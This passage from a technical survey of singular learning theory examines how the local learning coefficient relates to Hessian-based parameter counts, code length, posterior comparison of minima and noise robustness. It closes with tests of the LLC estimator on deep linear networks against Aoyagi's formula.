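If we drop every term that stays bounded as n grows, we get the BIC. The last term refines the BIC by giving solutions with low curvature a lower free energy, which is one way Bayesian arguments have favoured flat minima.

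At a degenerate minimum, det H is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity and the Laplace formula gives a free energy of minus infinity. The true free energy can't be lower than n L_n(ŵ), because the integrand exp(−n L_n(w)) is never larger than its value at ŵ. If an eigenvalue is tiny but positive, the formula gives a finite value, but that value can still be arbitrarily far below this bound. The approximating Gaussian then extends into regions where the quadratic expansion no longer approximates the loss and φ(ŵ) no longer approximates the prior.

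The standard repair keeps the prior's curvature inside the determinant. With the Gaussian prior above, the penalty for volume becomes

½ Σ log(1 + hᵢ/α)

A zero eigenvalue now adds nothing to the penalty. For a fixed prior, α is proportional to 1/n, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to log n is ½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α), again half of MacKay's count. MacKay's count therefore has the same role in the Laplace approximation at a given n as 2λ(w*) has in the exact free energy of a small neighbourhood when n is very large.

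The repair removes the infinity but leaves out the higher-order terms. For a direction in which the loss rises as w⁴, the repaired formula gives a penalty of 0, while the exact integral gives about 3.8 with a prior of variance one and a million examples. With a thousand such independent directions, the approximate free energy would be about 3,800 too low. The error per direction grows as ¼ log n.

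### Learning capacity

One can also measure how the free energy grows without using the Hessian at all. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, start from an analogy with physics in which the number of examples n corresponds to inverse temperature. In physics, heat capacity describes how the energy of a system changes with temperature. They define learning capacity in the same way. With U = dF_n/dn, which is approximately the average loss on a new example, the capacity is

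C = −n² dU/dn

If the free energy is nS + λ log n, then U = S + λ/n and C = λ. On a quadratic loss with a Gaussian prior, an exact calculation gives

C = ½ Σ (hᵢ/(hᵢ + α))²

with MacKay's fractions squared, as in the 2026 bounds for least squares. (The paper gives an approximation that requires the eigenvalues to be well above α.) For the four eigenvalues above, with a million examples and a prior of variance one, C is 1.41, against 1.45 for half of MacKay's count.

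To measure C, Chen and colleagues train 100 networks at each of several data set sizes, fit a curve to the test losses and differentiate it. LeNet, a small convolutional network with 43,746 weights, had a capacity of 231 ± 204 on handwritten digits. A Wide-ResNet with 298,542 weights had a capacity of 5,805 ± 1,145 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class version of the picture data. Both capacities are less than 2 per cent of the number of weights.

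Learning capacity measures how much more data would improve a given architecture and training method. It does not describe a particular set of weights, and it even applies to models without weights, such as random forests. Its agreement with the learning coefficient is less certain than the formula suggests, because the formula concerns Bayesian averages, whereas the experiments use individual networks trained by gradient descent. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights with SGLD instead, the estimated capacities were much higher.

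They also compared capacity with a Hessian count, the number of eigenvalues above a cutoff that depends on n and the prior. The two were similar in size. Their rank correlation was 0.99 for a fully connected network, but for LeNet it was 0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Counting parameters up to a tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues want an effective parameter count for interpretability research, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network implements. For this purpose, two weight settings are equivalent if they compute nearly the same function. The LLC is unsuitable because it depends on the average loss, which may be the same for different functions, and because its limit ε → 0 ignores weight changes that leave the loss nearly, but not exactly, the same.

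Their first change is to the loss. The behavioral loss is the average squared difference between the outputs at w and the outputs at w*, so it is zero exactly when the network gives the original output on every training input. Their second change is to stop before the limit and define an exponent at each tolerance:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε

The effective parameter count is 2λ(ε), computed with the behavioral loss. The paper illustrates it with the loss c²w² + w⁴ for small c, where λ(ε) falls from ½ to ¼ as ε grows. For c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.495 at ε = 10⁻⁶, ⅓ at ε = 0.0002 and 0.26 at ε = 0.01. The paper places the change at ε ≈ c^(1/4), which would be 0.56, but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴ = 0.0001. Half of MacKay's count also starts at ½ for small α, but it falls to 0 as α grows because it does not include the quartic term.

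The exponent of the behavioral loss can be lower than that of the training loss, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it can't, since keeping the function the same is stricter than keeping the loss the same. Their reasoning holds for the sets of equivalent parameters, but the exponent also depends on how fast the loss rises outside them. Consider a model that outputs w² when the right answer is always −1. The squared error is (w² + 1)², which rises as 2w² from its minimum at w = 0, so the LLC is ½. The behavioral loss is w⁴, with an exponent of ¼. The function hardly changes near w = 0, but its error there is large, so even a small change in the function noticeably changes the training loss.

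How to choose ε is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing it on the question being studied, for example on how much networks trained from different random initializations differ.

The counts treat a single direction as follows:

| Quantity | Loss ½hw² | Loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Half the Hessian rank | ½ | 0 |
| Half of MacKay's count | ½ · h/(h + α) | 0 |
| Theoretical LLC | ½ | ¼ |
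| Estimate λ̂ | ½ · h/(h + γ/(nβ)) | about ¼ if γ is small |
| Learning capacity | ½ · (h/(h + α))² | about ¼ for large n |
| λ(ε) of the loss | ½ | ¼ |

### Measuring both on one network

If λ̂ and half of MacKay's count agreed on trained networks, λ̂ would add little information beyond the Hessian. Testing whether they agree requires measuring both on the same weights, which is rarely done. The closest experiment is in an appendix to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which computes the LLC estimate, the Hessian trace and an approximate Hessian rank for a small language model throughout training.

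The Hessian trace reflected some of the same stages of training as the LLC estimate, but it missed the boundary between the second and third stages and kept rising after the fourth, when the LLC estimate had mostly levelled off. The rank estimate was less informative. To count eigenvalues above a cutoff, the method approximates a step function by a polynomial, applies it to the Hessian and estimates the trace of the result from products with random vectors. The largest eigenvalue during training was about 5,000. One version used a fixed cutoff of 500, and another set the cutoff at 7 per cent of the largest eigenvalue at each step. Both curves varied little relative to their size, disagreed with each other and missed stage boundaries that appeared in the other measures. The paper calls these results preliminary and inconclusive.

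A mismatch of scale may be part of the reason. For λ̂ to discount eigenvalues below 500, γ would have to be 500 times nβ, but in the examples above nβ was far larger than γ. The rank therefore counted only the few stiffest directions, while λ̂ probably included many more. The appendix mentions Bushnaq's suggestion to choose the cutoff by how much dropping all smaller eigenvalues would change the loss, and also proposes starting with a model small enough for the whole spectrum to be computed exactly.

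MacKay's count, the trace of H(H + αI)⁻¹, would be a more natural comparison than the rank because it is a smooth function of the Hessian and needs no artificial cutoff. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* already estimates a similar trace with random vectors and an iterative linear solver. Setting α to γ/(nβ) would put the count on the same scale as λ̂, and the difference between them would measure how much of λ̂ comes from the shape of the loss beyond its curvature. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

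## What the coefficient says about code length, volume and robustness

The last three sections treated the LLC as a count of parameters. Researchers also use it to describe code length in bits, which solution a Bayesian would prefer, how large the low-loss region is, and how much noise the weights can withstand. Theorems support the uses for code length and Bayesian preference. Conclusions about volume and robustness to noise can be wrong at any tolerance or noise level that matters in practice.

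### Bits per halving of the tolerance

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a long list of random points in the ball around w*. The sender wants to communicate some parameter whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε, and does so by sending the position of the first such point on the list. If a thousandth of the ball has low enough loss, that position is typically around a thousand, and it takes about ten bits to write down. In general the message takes about

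−log₂(V(ε) / Vol(B))

bits, where Vol(B) is the volume of the ball. Lau and colleagues start from this number as a measure of the complexity of the low-loss set, but it depends on ε. The volume law shows how. When the multiplicity is 1, halving a small ε divides V(ε) by 2^λ(w*), so it adds λ(w*) bits to the message.

An LLC of 100 therefore means that each halving of the tolerance adds 100 bits. In a regular model, each halving adds half a bit per parameter, because halving the excess loss of a quadratic requires √2 times the precision in each weight. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ adds a quarter of a bit. A multiplicity above 1 reduces the number of added bits slightly, by about 0.07 for m = 2 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

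The LLC is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution each time the allowed excess loss is halved. The total number of bits also includes a constant, which can differ by any amount between two solutions with the same LLC.

### A code for the training data

The message above describes only a parameter. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about sending a whole data set. The theorem belongs to the theory of minimum description length, which evaluates a hypothesis by the length of the shortest message that conveys both it and the data.

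Any distribution p defines a code in which an outcome x takes −log p(x) units. With natural logarithms the units are nats, each about 1.44 bits. The receiver can decode the data only after learning which p the sender used, so the message has two parts, a description of p and the data encoded with p. Its redundancy R_n is its length minus the length the data would take if both sides already knew the true distribution q. For n independent examples from a distribution q that the model can represent, there is a two-part code with

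R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

where λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the whole model.

The proof constructs the code. A finite message can't single out one distribution from a continuum, so sender and receiver first agree on a finite grid of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model lies within Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of a grid point. The code length of a grid point p* is

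log(Vol(W) / V_p*(ε))

where Vol(W) is the volume of the parameter space and V_p*(ε) is the volume of the parameters whose distributions lie within ε of p*. Distributions that take up a lot of parameter space get short codes. The construction is slightly loose here, because these regions overlap and their shares of the space can add up to more than 1, which no code allows. Urdshals and colleagues treat the shares as approximate and note that a careful choice of grid points makes the difference small.

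The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, moves to the nearest grid point p*, and sends the code for p* followed by the data. The redundancy is then

R_n = log(Vol(W) / V_p*(ε)) + Σ log(q(xᵢ) / p*(xᵢ))

Let ε = a/n for some constant a. The sum on the right has mean n times the divergence between q and p*. By a theorem of Watanabe, the best-fitting distribution lies at a divergence of order 1/n from q, and moving to the grid adds at most another multiple of 1/n, so the mean stays bounded. (Divergences nearly add up like distances here, though not in general, because the theorem assumes a fixed minimum probability for every outcome, which makes the divergence comparable to a squared distance.) The fluctuations also stay bounded, since the variance of each term is proportional to the divergence.

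The grid point p* depends on the data, but it is close enough to q that V_p*(ε) lies between the volumes around q at two constant multiples of ε. By the volume law, the first part is then λ log(1/ε) − (m − 1) log log(1/ε) plus a bounded term, and substituting ε = a/n gives the theorem.

In the model of two coins, the excess loss is θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴. For a million pairs of tosses, the code's grid must resolve differences in excess loss of about 10⁻⁶. This requires specifying θ₁ to within about 0.001, which takes about ten bits, but θ₂ only to within about 0.02, which takes about five. The total of about fifteen bits agrees with λ log n, which is 10.4 nats, or about 15 bits, for λ = ¾. A regular model with two parameters would need about twenty bits.

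A grid finer than 1/n lengthens the description of p* without shortening the data much, because the best-fitting distribution is already about 1/n from the truth. A grid g times coarser than 1/n shortens the description by λ log g but lengthens the data by an amount of order g, which is larger than the saving when g is large. If V(ε) = ε^λ exactly and the data take nε extra nats, the total nε − λ log ε is smallest at ε = λ/n, where the redundancy is λ log n + λ − λ log λ. The last two terms do not grow with n, so they fall within the theorem's bounded term, but for λ = 100 they add up to −361 nats, about a quarter of the size of λ log n for a million examples (1,382 nats).

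### From the theorem to one trained network

The theorem shows that a code of this length exists, but not that it is the shortest. The free energy has the same leading terms because it is the length of the data under a code that averages over the prior instead of naming one distribution. Nobody could use the two-part code for a large network, because it requires the volumes V_p*(ε).

Urdshals and colleagues also assume a finite set of outcomes, which they regard as a convenience, and independent examples, which they call a severe weakness for language because words in a text depend on one another. One can instead treat each stretch of text that a model reads at once as a single example. They consider this reasonable for the loss in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text), but say it does not cover what models gain from later fine-tuning.

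For a trained network, the larger gap is that λ belongs to the whole model, whereas a saved checkpoint may have a higher LLC and an imperfect fit. Urdshals and colleagues bridge the gap with an argument they describe as less formal. Round each weight to a grid with spacing h, so that each grid cell has a volume of about h^d. Rounding should be harmless if a cell has no more volume than the low-loss region, h^d ≤ V(ε). Ignoring multiplicity, this gives

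bits per weight ≈ (λ(w*) / d) · log₂(1/ε)

or λ(w*) log₂(1/ε) bits for the network, the same price per halving as before.

But comparing volumes doesn't guarantee that the cell fits inside the region, as they acknowledge by calling the comparison a surrogate. For the loss u² in two variables, with ε = 10⁻⁴, the low-loss region is a strip of half-width 0.01. In a square of side 1 its area is 0.02, so the volume condition allows a spacing of 0.14. Rounding could then move u by 0.07 and raise the loss to about 0.005, fifty times the tolerance. To guarantee that the loss stays within tolerance, ordinary rounding needs a grid fine enough for the narrowest direction, which gives the flat direction the same number of bits although it needs none. The volume condition suits an encoder that searches for any grid point with low loss, since a randomly placed grid has on average V(ε)/h^d points in the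 region. How well the LLC predicts the compression of real networks is therefore an empirical question, which Urdshals and colleagues also investigated.

### Weighing two minima

A network at w* that doesn't fit perfectly uses extra bits on every example. Adding them to the cost of the description gives a total code length of about

n L(w*) + λ(w*) log n

which is also the leading part of the local free energy. A Bayesian comparing two minima gives more posterior weight to the one with the smaller total. Suppose their LLCs are 50 and 40 and there are 100,000 examples. The difference in complexity is 10 × log(100,000), about 115 nats, so at equal loss the simpler minimum gets e¹¹⁵ ≈ 10⁵⁰ times as much weight. The more complex one catches up if its loss is lower by 115/100,000, or 0.00115 per example.

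A tiny gap in loss can thus offset a difference of ten in LLC, and its effect grows with more data. If the gap is 0.001 and the simpler minimum has an LLC lower by ten, the posterior favors the simpler minimum by 15 nats at 100,000 examples and the other by 78 nats at 200,000. The two are equal at about 117,000 examples, and around that point nearly all the posterior weight moves from one to the other, which is called a phase transition. In a regular model the complexity term is (d/2) log n at every minimum, so only the loss and the bounded terms can cause a phase transition.

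The bounded terms are a weak point of this reading. If the loss near the simpler minimum is a sum of 80 squares, making each of its 80 curvatures 18 times as large adds 40 log 18 ≈ 116 nats to its free energy, enough to cancel the advantage of the lower LLC. In his AXRP interview, Murfet said more generally that the theory does not determine the lower-order terms, so the predicted transitions might not occur even in small models. He said that experiments on small systems did show them.

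The comparison also describes a Bayesian who updates on more and more data, while networks learn by gradient descent. Murfet said that applying the prediction to training isn't theoretically justified at present. One can assume that the two processes are similar and test the prediction.

### Exponents at a finite tolerance

A lower LLC guarantees a larger low-loss volume only when ε is small enough. Suppose the volume is ε at one solution and 10⁻⁶ ε^(1/2) at another, so that their LLCs are 1 and ½. The two volumes are equal at ε = 10⁻¹². At ε = 0.001, the solution with the higher LLC has about 30,000 times more low-loss volume. At ε = 1, the code for the lower-LLC solution is about 20 bits longer, and the gap shrinks by half a bit each time ε halves, so it closes after about 40 halvings. In the Bayesian comparison the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, so the lower-LLC solution would have the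 larger volume only beyond about a trillion examples.

A tiny change in the problem can also change the exponent. The network b(ax)² has an LLC of ¼ at the origin if the true rule is y = 0. If the rule is y = 0.001x² instead, the excess loss is proportional to (ba² − 0.001)². This loss is zero along smooth curves and rises quadratically away from them, so the LLC is ½ at every minimum. The low-loss area still shrinks roughly as ε^(1/4) until ε reaches about a millionth, so an experiment at larger tolerances could not distinguish the two rules.

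*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an online essay on singular learning theory (SLT), argues that this is the normal situation. Almost any small error in a model of the loss, such as an approximation in how a network represents a function, destroys the interesting singularities. The singularity of an idealized loss therefore doesn't predict the singularity of the true loss, however close the two losses are.

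A second essay, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, extends the objection to a case where the theory is exact in the limit, a two-layer network that learns the zero function. It compares asking which singularity controls generalization to asking for the polynomial degree of a function that may not be a polynomial. For example, the tanh network with 100 hidden units and all its weights at zero has an LLC of at most 5, but the derivation of that bound uses derivatives of tanh up to order 19. With weights of size 0.1 and inputs of size 1, the term of order 19 changes the output of each unit by less than 10⁻²⁰ and the loss of the network by less than 10⁻³⁵, which is too small to detect with any real training set.

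These objections concern the theoretical LLC. Reading λ̂ as an effective exponent at the scale set by nβ and γ is safer than reading it as an approximation to the limit. However, the theorems about codes and free energy then no longer apply to it directly.

### Robustness to noise in the weights

Dividing the estimator by nβ, with β = 1/log n, gives

E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) = λ̂ log n / n

For an estimate of 100 and a million examples, the right-hand side is about 0.0014. A network with a low λ̂ tolerates the noise in this formula, but it may not tolerate other noise in its weights. The formula's noise comes from the sampling distribution, which spreads far along flat directions and stays close to w* along steep ones.

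Under Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ in every weight, the average loss instead rises by approximately ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator resembles this increase, which PAC-Bayes theory, an approach to proving generalization bounds, uses as a measure of flatness. The two differ in the distribution of the noise.

The LLC and robustness to perturbation can rank solutions in opposite orders. For example, the loss 10⁶w⁴ has an LLC of ¼ and the loss 10⁻⁶w² has an LLC of ½, but a perturbation of size 1 raises the first by a million and the second by a millionth. The first rises less only for perturbations smaller than 10⁻⁶, where both losses are below 10⁻¹⁸. With a million examples and γ = 1, the estimate λ̂ is 0.25 for the first and 0.06 for the second, which matches their order of robustness because λ̂ discounts curvatures below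 γ/(nβ).

Urdshals and colleagues tried both kinds of fixed noise on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with higher estimated LLCs mostly tolerated less noise. When the noise was the same size for all weights, the relation was more complicated, probably because the weights changed in size during training.

### Complexity relative to an architecture

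All of these interpretations depend on the architecture. In the lookup-table model w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, the simple function f₁ has an LLC of ½ and the table f₂ has an LLC of 1/16. With a million examples, λ log n is therefore about 10 bits when f₁ is the true function and 1.2 bits when f₂ is. The table adds so few bits because sender and receiver already share it as part of the model. Raising the exponent from 8 to k would lower the table's LLC to 1/(2k), which approaches zero as k grows.

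Lau and colleagues use this example to distinguish a parameter's complexity for a particular model from model-independent complexity. The standard measure of the latter is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. It depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all functions. The LLC has no comparable guarantee across architectures.

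Their discussion was partly a reply to Joar Skalse, who argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. Its theorems show that a Bayesian learner does well relative to the prior built into its own model. This implies that the learner will do well on real problems only if functions with a low learning coefficient are simple in the sense that matters for those problems, which the theory does not guarantee. Skalse added that the theorems concern the limit of infinite data, where classical results already guarantee generalization for any learner of limited capacity, so they do not explain why networks generalize from much less data.

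Skalse's example was a polynomial model with 15 parameters,

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Near the solution f(x) = x⁴, many parameters can move without changing the function, and near f(x) = 1 fewer can. Skalse inferred that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, so the model favours the more complicated function. This is wrong in detail because it relies on counting flat directions. If the inputs vary enough to determine the polynomial, each of its five coefficients adds exactly ½ to the LLC, whether its correct value is 0 or 1 and however many parameters are multiplied to produce it. The LLC is therefore 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity can reach 11 for x⁴ and only 7 for the constant, which still favours x⁴, but through the log log n term. The lookup-table model illustrates Skalse's general point without this error.

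Murfet's reply separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all, given that the BIC seems to rule it out. He thought the theory came close to answering this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit, relatively finite variance and the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. He agreed that the theory doesn't answer this, but in his view it reduces the question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data. That reduction is somewhat informative because the expected error of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n, so with 100,000 examples a learning coefficient of 50 corresponds to an excess loss of 0.0005. He also described the LLC as how much information it takes to refine a parameter that is already almost right, which depends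 on the model in a way that Kolmogorov complexity does not.

Lau and colleagues also concede that a bias towards low LLC can't by itself explain a bias towards simple functions, and that such an explanation would be a tautology. But they consider their own counterexample contrived, because the weights of a real network define an algorithm, much like source code, rather than selecting between two prepared functions. They think the LLC might be independent of the model for some broad class of networks, and leave this to future work.

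Small networks provide some evidence for this. One example is a network of two tanh units without biases, f(x) = b₁ tanh(a₁x) + b₂ tanh(a₂x). If the true function needs both units, the LLC is 2, half the number of weights. If it needs only one, there are solutions with b₂ = 0 and any a₂, where the LLC is 3/2. If the true function is zero, it needs neither unit, and the LLC is 1 or less. Functions that a smaller network could compute therefore have more degenerate solutions in the larger one. Skalse accepted that low learning coefficients and simplicity probably go together in neural networks.

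By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed about how much the theory contributes, but not about the mathematics. Skalse held that assuming the map from parameters to functions favours simple functions is enough to explain generalization without the learning coefficient, so researchers should study the map directly. Murfet considered the link between λ and generalization error real progress, but thought the theory was mainly useful, at least for now, for understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training.

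## Checks against networks with known values

Testing the estimator requires networks whose theoretical LLC is known. Nobody knows it for a large image classifier or a language model, so the error of λ̂ there is unknown too. The largest family with calculated values is deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose Hessian rank Singh and colleagues calculated. The function such a network computes is just a matrix, but its minima can differ a great deal.

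### Two 2×2 matrices

Let f(x) = BAx, where A and B are 2×2 matrices, so that the network has eight weights. If the correct output is always zero, then for suitably scaled inputs the excess loss is

L(A, B) = ‖BA‖²

the sum of the squares of the four entries of BA. Every minimum satisfies BA = 0 and computes the zero function, but the LLC is not the same at all of them.

If A is invertible, BA = 0 implies B = 0. Near such a point, one can use the entries of A and C = BA as coordinates, since B = CA⁻¹ is a smooth function of them. The loss is then ‖C‖², a sum of four squares, so the Hessian has rank 4 and the LLC is 2.

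Suppose that A and B both have rank 1 and BA = 0. Small changes dA and dB change the product by dB·A + B·dA. Each term ranges over a two-dimensional space of matrices, and the two spaces share one dimension, so the Hessian rank is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The nearby minima form a smooth surface of dimension 5, because it takes three numbers to choose a rank-1 matrix A and two more to choose a B with BA = 0. This dimension equals the 8 parameters minus the Hessian rank, so the point is minimally singular and its LLC is half the Hessian rank, or 3/2.

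At the origin, where both matrices are zero, the loss is of fourth order and the Hessian vanishes. The Hessian bounds only place the LLC between 0 and 2. Its value is 3/2, which follows from integrating exp(−N‖BA‖²) over B with A fixed, and then over A. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ be the singular values of A, the factors by which it stretches two perpendicular directions. Most of the integral comes from matrices A with s₁ of order 1 and s₂ of order 1/√N, which are nearly of rank 1. They make up a fraction of about 1/√N of all A, and for each of them the integral over B is of order 1/N, so the total shrinks as N^(−3/2). Most of the low-loss volume around the origin therefore lies near pairs of rank-1 matrices, which is why the origin has the same LLC as they do.

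At the remaining kind of minimum, one matrix has rank 1 and the other is zero. If A is the rank-1 matrix, the loss near such a point behaves like b₁² + b₂² + δ²(b₃² + b₄²), where the bᵢ are the entries of B in suitable coordinates and δ measures how far A is from rank 1. The first two terms contribute 1 to the LLC and the last contributes ½.

| Minimum | Hessian rank | Half the rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
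| One matrix invertible, the other zero | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both of rank 1 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| One of rank 1, the other zero | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both zero | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |

### Aoyagi's formula

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published the learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any depth and any widths. The true function must be linear, with a rank no larger than the narrowest layer, so that the network can represent it exactly, as *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains. Let r be the rank of the true matrix and H_in and H_out the numbers of inputs and outputs. The spare width of a layer is Δ = H − r, its width minus the rank it needs to carry, and the input and output count as layers too. After some algebra, the formula in Lau and colleagues becomes

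λ = ½ r (H_in + H_out − r) + ¼ [ S²/ℓ − Σ Δ² + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ ]

The sum Σ Δ² runs over the ℓ + 1 layers with the least spare width, S is their total spare width, and a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. The number ℓ is chosen so that these layers are exactly those with a spare width of at most S/ℓ. A hidden layer with more spare width does not affect λ, and an input or output layer with more affects only the first term.

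The term ½ r (H_in + H_out − r) is half the number of independent entries in a matrix of rank r. The bracket comes from the spare width and is zero if any layer has none. The network with 21,000 weights above has 10 outputs and a matrix of rank 10, so its output layer has no spare width and λ = 500.

For the two 2×2 matrices and the zero function, r = 0 and all three layers have spare width 2. Then ℓ = 2, S = 6 and a = 0, so λ = ¼ (36/2 − 12) = 3/2. For abx with true rule y = 0, the widths are all 1, S = 3 and a = 1, and the formula gives ¼ (9/2 − 3 + ½) = ½, which matches the exponent at the crossing of the two axes. The formula would give 3/8 without the remainder term.

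The formula also shows how little depth costs. Suppose that every layer has width 100 and the true function is zero:

| Weight matrices | Weights | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,525 |

λ stays at 2,525 beyond 100 matrices. Lau and colleagues evaluated the formula for random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths of 100 to 2,000, and also found that λ falls with depth while the number of weights grows. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* extends the result to linear networks with biases, where the formula differs slightly.

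### Estimates for random deep linear networks

When Lau, Murfet and Wei proposed the estimator in 2023, they had shown that it recovers the true coefficient in models with two parameters, but not in larger ones. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested it on random deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues report the same experiment with the same settings, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

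Each network had a random depth and random widths. Its weights were drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each weight matrix then had a ½ chance of having its rank reduced to a random value. The resulting weights were the true parameter w*. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the labels were the network's own outputs. Each SGLD run used batches of 500 examples and a pull of γ = 1, and only the last tenth of its steps counted towards λ̂.

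| Weights (order of magnitude) | Layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | n | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
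| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

The estimates were close to the values from Aoyagi's formula at all six sizes. Both papers plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each size but give no typical value. Their main comparison uses logarithmic axes that span several orders of magnitude, so an error of 10 or 20 per cent is hard to see.

In further runs, stochastic gradient descent first trained a network for 50,000 steps, and the sampler started from the solution it found instead of from w*. The estimates were about as accurate. Lau and colleagues cite these runs as evidence that using the same data for training and estimation does no harm, but a bias was unlikely to appear here because the labels contained no noise for training to fit. Noise-free labels also remove the random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)) that λ̂ would otherwise have, although that error is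 at most about one per cent of an LLC in the thousands.

The table lists 545 runs, while the paper's account of its computing time counts about 600, including failures. Runs failed when the sampler became unstable and the loss grew without limit. The authors tuned the step size once for each size of network and not for each network. To check it, they used the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that rejects some of its proposed steps to correct the error due to finite step size. A low acceptance probability means that the steps are too large. Most runs had a high value, but some had a low one, which suggests that a few of the surviving estimates are unreliable too. If the failures were mostly networks with unusually steep losses, the results flatter the estimator slightly. Lau and colleagues recommend an average acceptance probability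 of 0.9 to 0.95. (They advise increasing the step size below that range, but this must be a slip, since smaller steps raise acceptance.)

### One minimum and the whole model

Aoyagi's formula gives the learning coefficient of the whole model, which is the smallest LLC among the global minima. The sampler computes λ̂ around one of those minima. Lau et al. and Furman and Lau both note this difference. They expected the two values to be close for deep linear networks but were not certain.

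For some of the networks, the LLC equals half the Hessian rank. If the rank of the true matrix equals the width of the narrowest layer, small changes to the weights from any global minimum can move the product in every direction that keeps this rank. Every global minimum is then minimally singular, with an LLC of ½ r (H_in + H_out − r). These networks are a fair test of the sampler, but they can't show that λ̂ detects anything beyond the Hessian, because half the Hessian rank would give the same values.

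If the true matrix has a lower rank, different minima can have different LLCs. For example, if a network has two 100×100 matrices, one invertible and the other of rank 50, the product can move in any direction, so the LLC is 100²/2 = 5,000. The formula gives 4,687.5, which is 6 per cent lower. If the second matrix is zero, the LLC is still 5,000, but the formula gives 3,750. With 100 matrices of this size, one zero and the rest invertible, the LLC is again 5,000, almost twice the formula's 2,525. The random construction produces points of this kind whenever it reduces the rank of a single matrix in a network of equal widths. Its widths were random, which makes large gaps less common, but an accurate estimator should still give values somewhat above the formula's for part of the sample.

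The strength of the pull towards w* also affects which number the estimator approximates. In the 2×2 example, the LLC is 2 at the point where A is the identity and B = 0. With a million examples, the noiseless value of λ̂ is also 2.0 when γ = 100. When γ = 1, as in the experiment, it is 1.5, because the pull is so weak that most samples lie near matrices A of rank 1. With a weak pull, the estimate therefore tends towards the coefficient of the whole model if the sampler runs for long enough.

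The experiment's runs were probably too short for that. Each SGLD step adds noise with a variance equal to the step size, so after T steps a weight has moved about √(T × step size) along a flat direction. For the settings in the table, this is between 0.03 and 0.07, while the weights are of order 1. The number of steps therefore limited how far the samples spread more than γ did. Even such small movements may matter for large matrices, because a large random square matrix has some singular values close to zero. Further experiments would be needed to tell whether the agreement with the formula reflects the LLC at w* or that of more degenerate minima nearby.

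### Rescaled layers

Furman and Lau also tested whether λ̂ changes under the layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used in their critique of sharpness. They varied the rescaling factor α over eight orders of magnitude in small ReLU networks, and the estimates stayed the same within statistical error.

Furman and Lau had to change the sampler to do this, because rescaling makes the loss much steeper in some directions and the ordinary sampler would need tiny steps. For the loss (ab − 1)², the curvature at the point (α, 1/α) is 50 million times as large when α = 10⁴ as when α = 1. They multiplied the step size in each layer by a factor set by hand from the known value of α, a technique called preconditioning.

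If we ignore the pull towards w*, a sampler with matching factors takes the same steps in the rescaled network as the ordinary sampler takes in the original one, but in different units. The two estimates then agree even if both are wrong. The test shows that a sampler can respect the symmetry when it is given the rescaling in advance, but it provides little evidence that the estimates are accurate. In a trained network nobody knows the right factors, and Furman and Lau note that the sampler would have to learn them as it runs.

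### Which sampler to use

SGLD takes gradients from small batches, so it lacks the formal guarantees of samplers that use the whole data set. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA on data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, using a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty ReLU units and ten outputs. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates at every size, and SGLD was much faster on the large data sets. Nobody knows the true LLC of this network, so the comparison only rules out errors that the small batches introduce. Both samplers started at the same w* with the same step size, and could share other errors.

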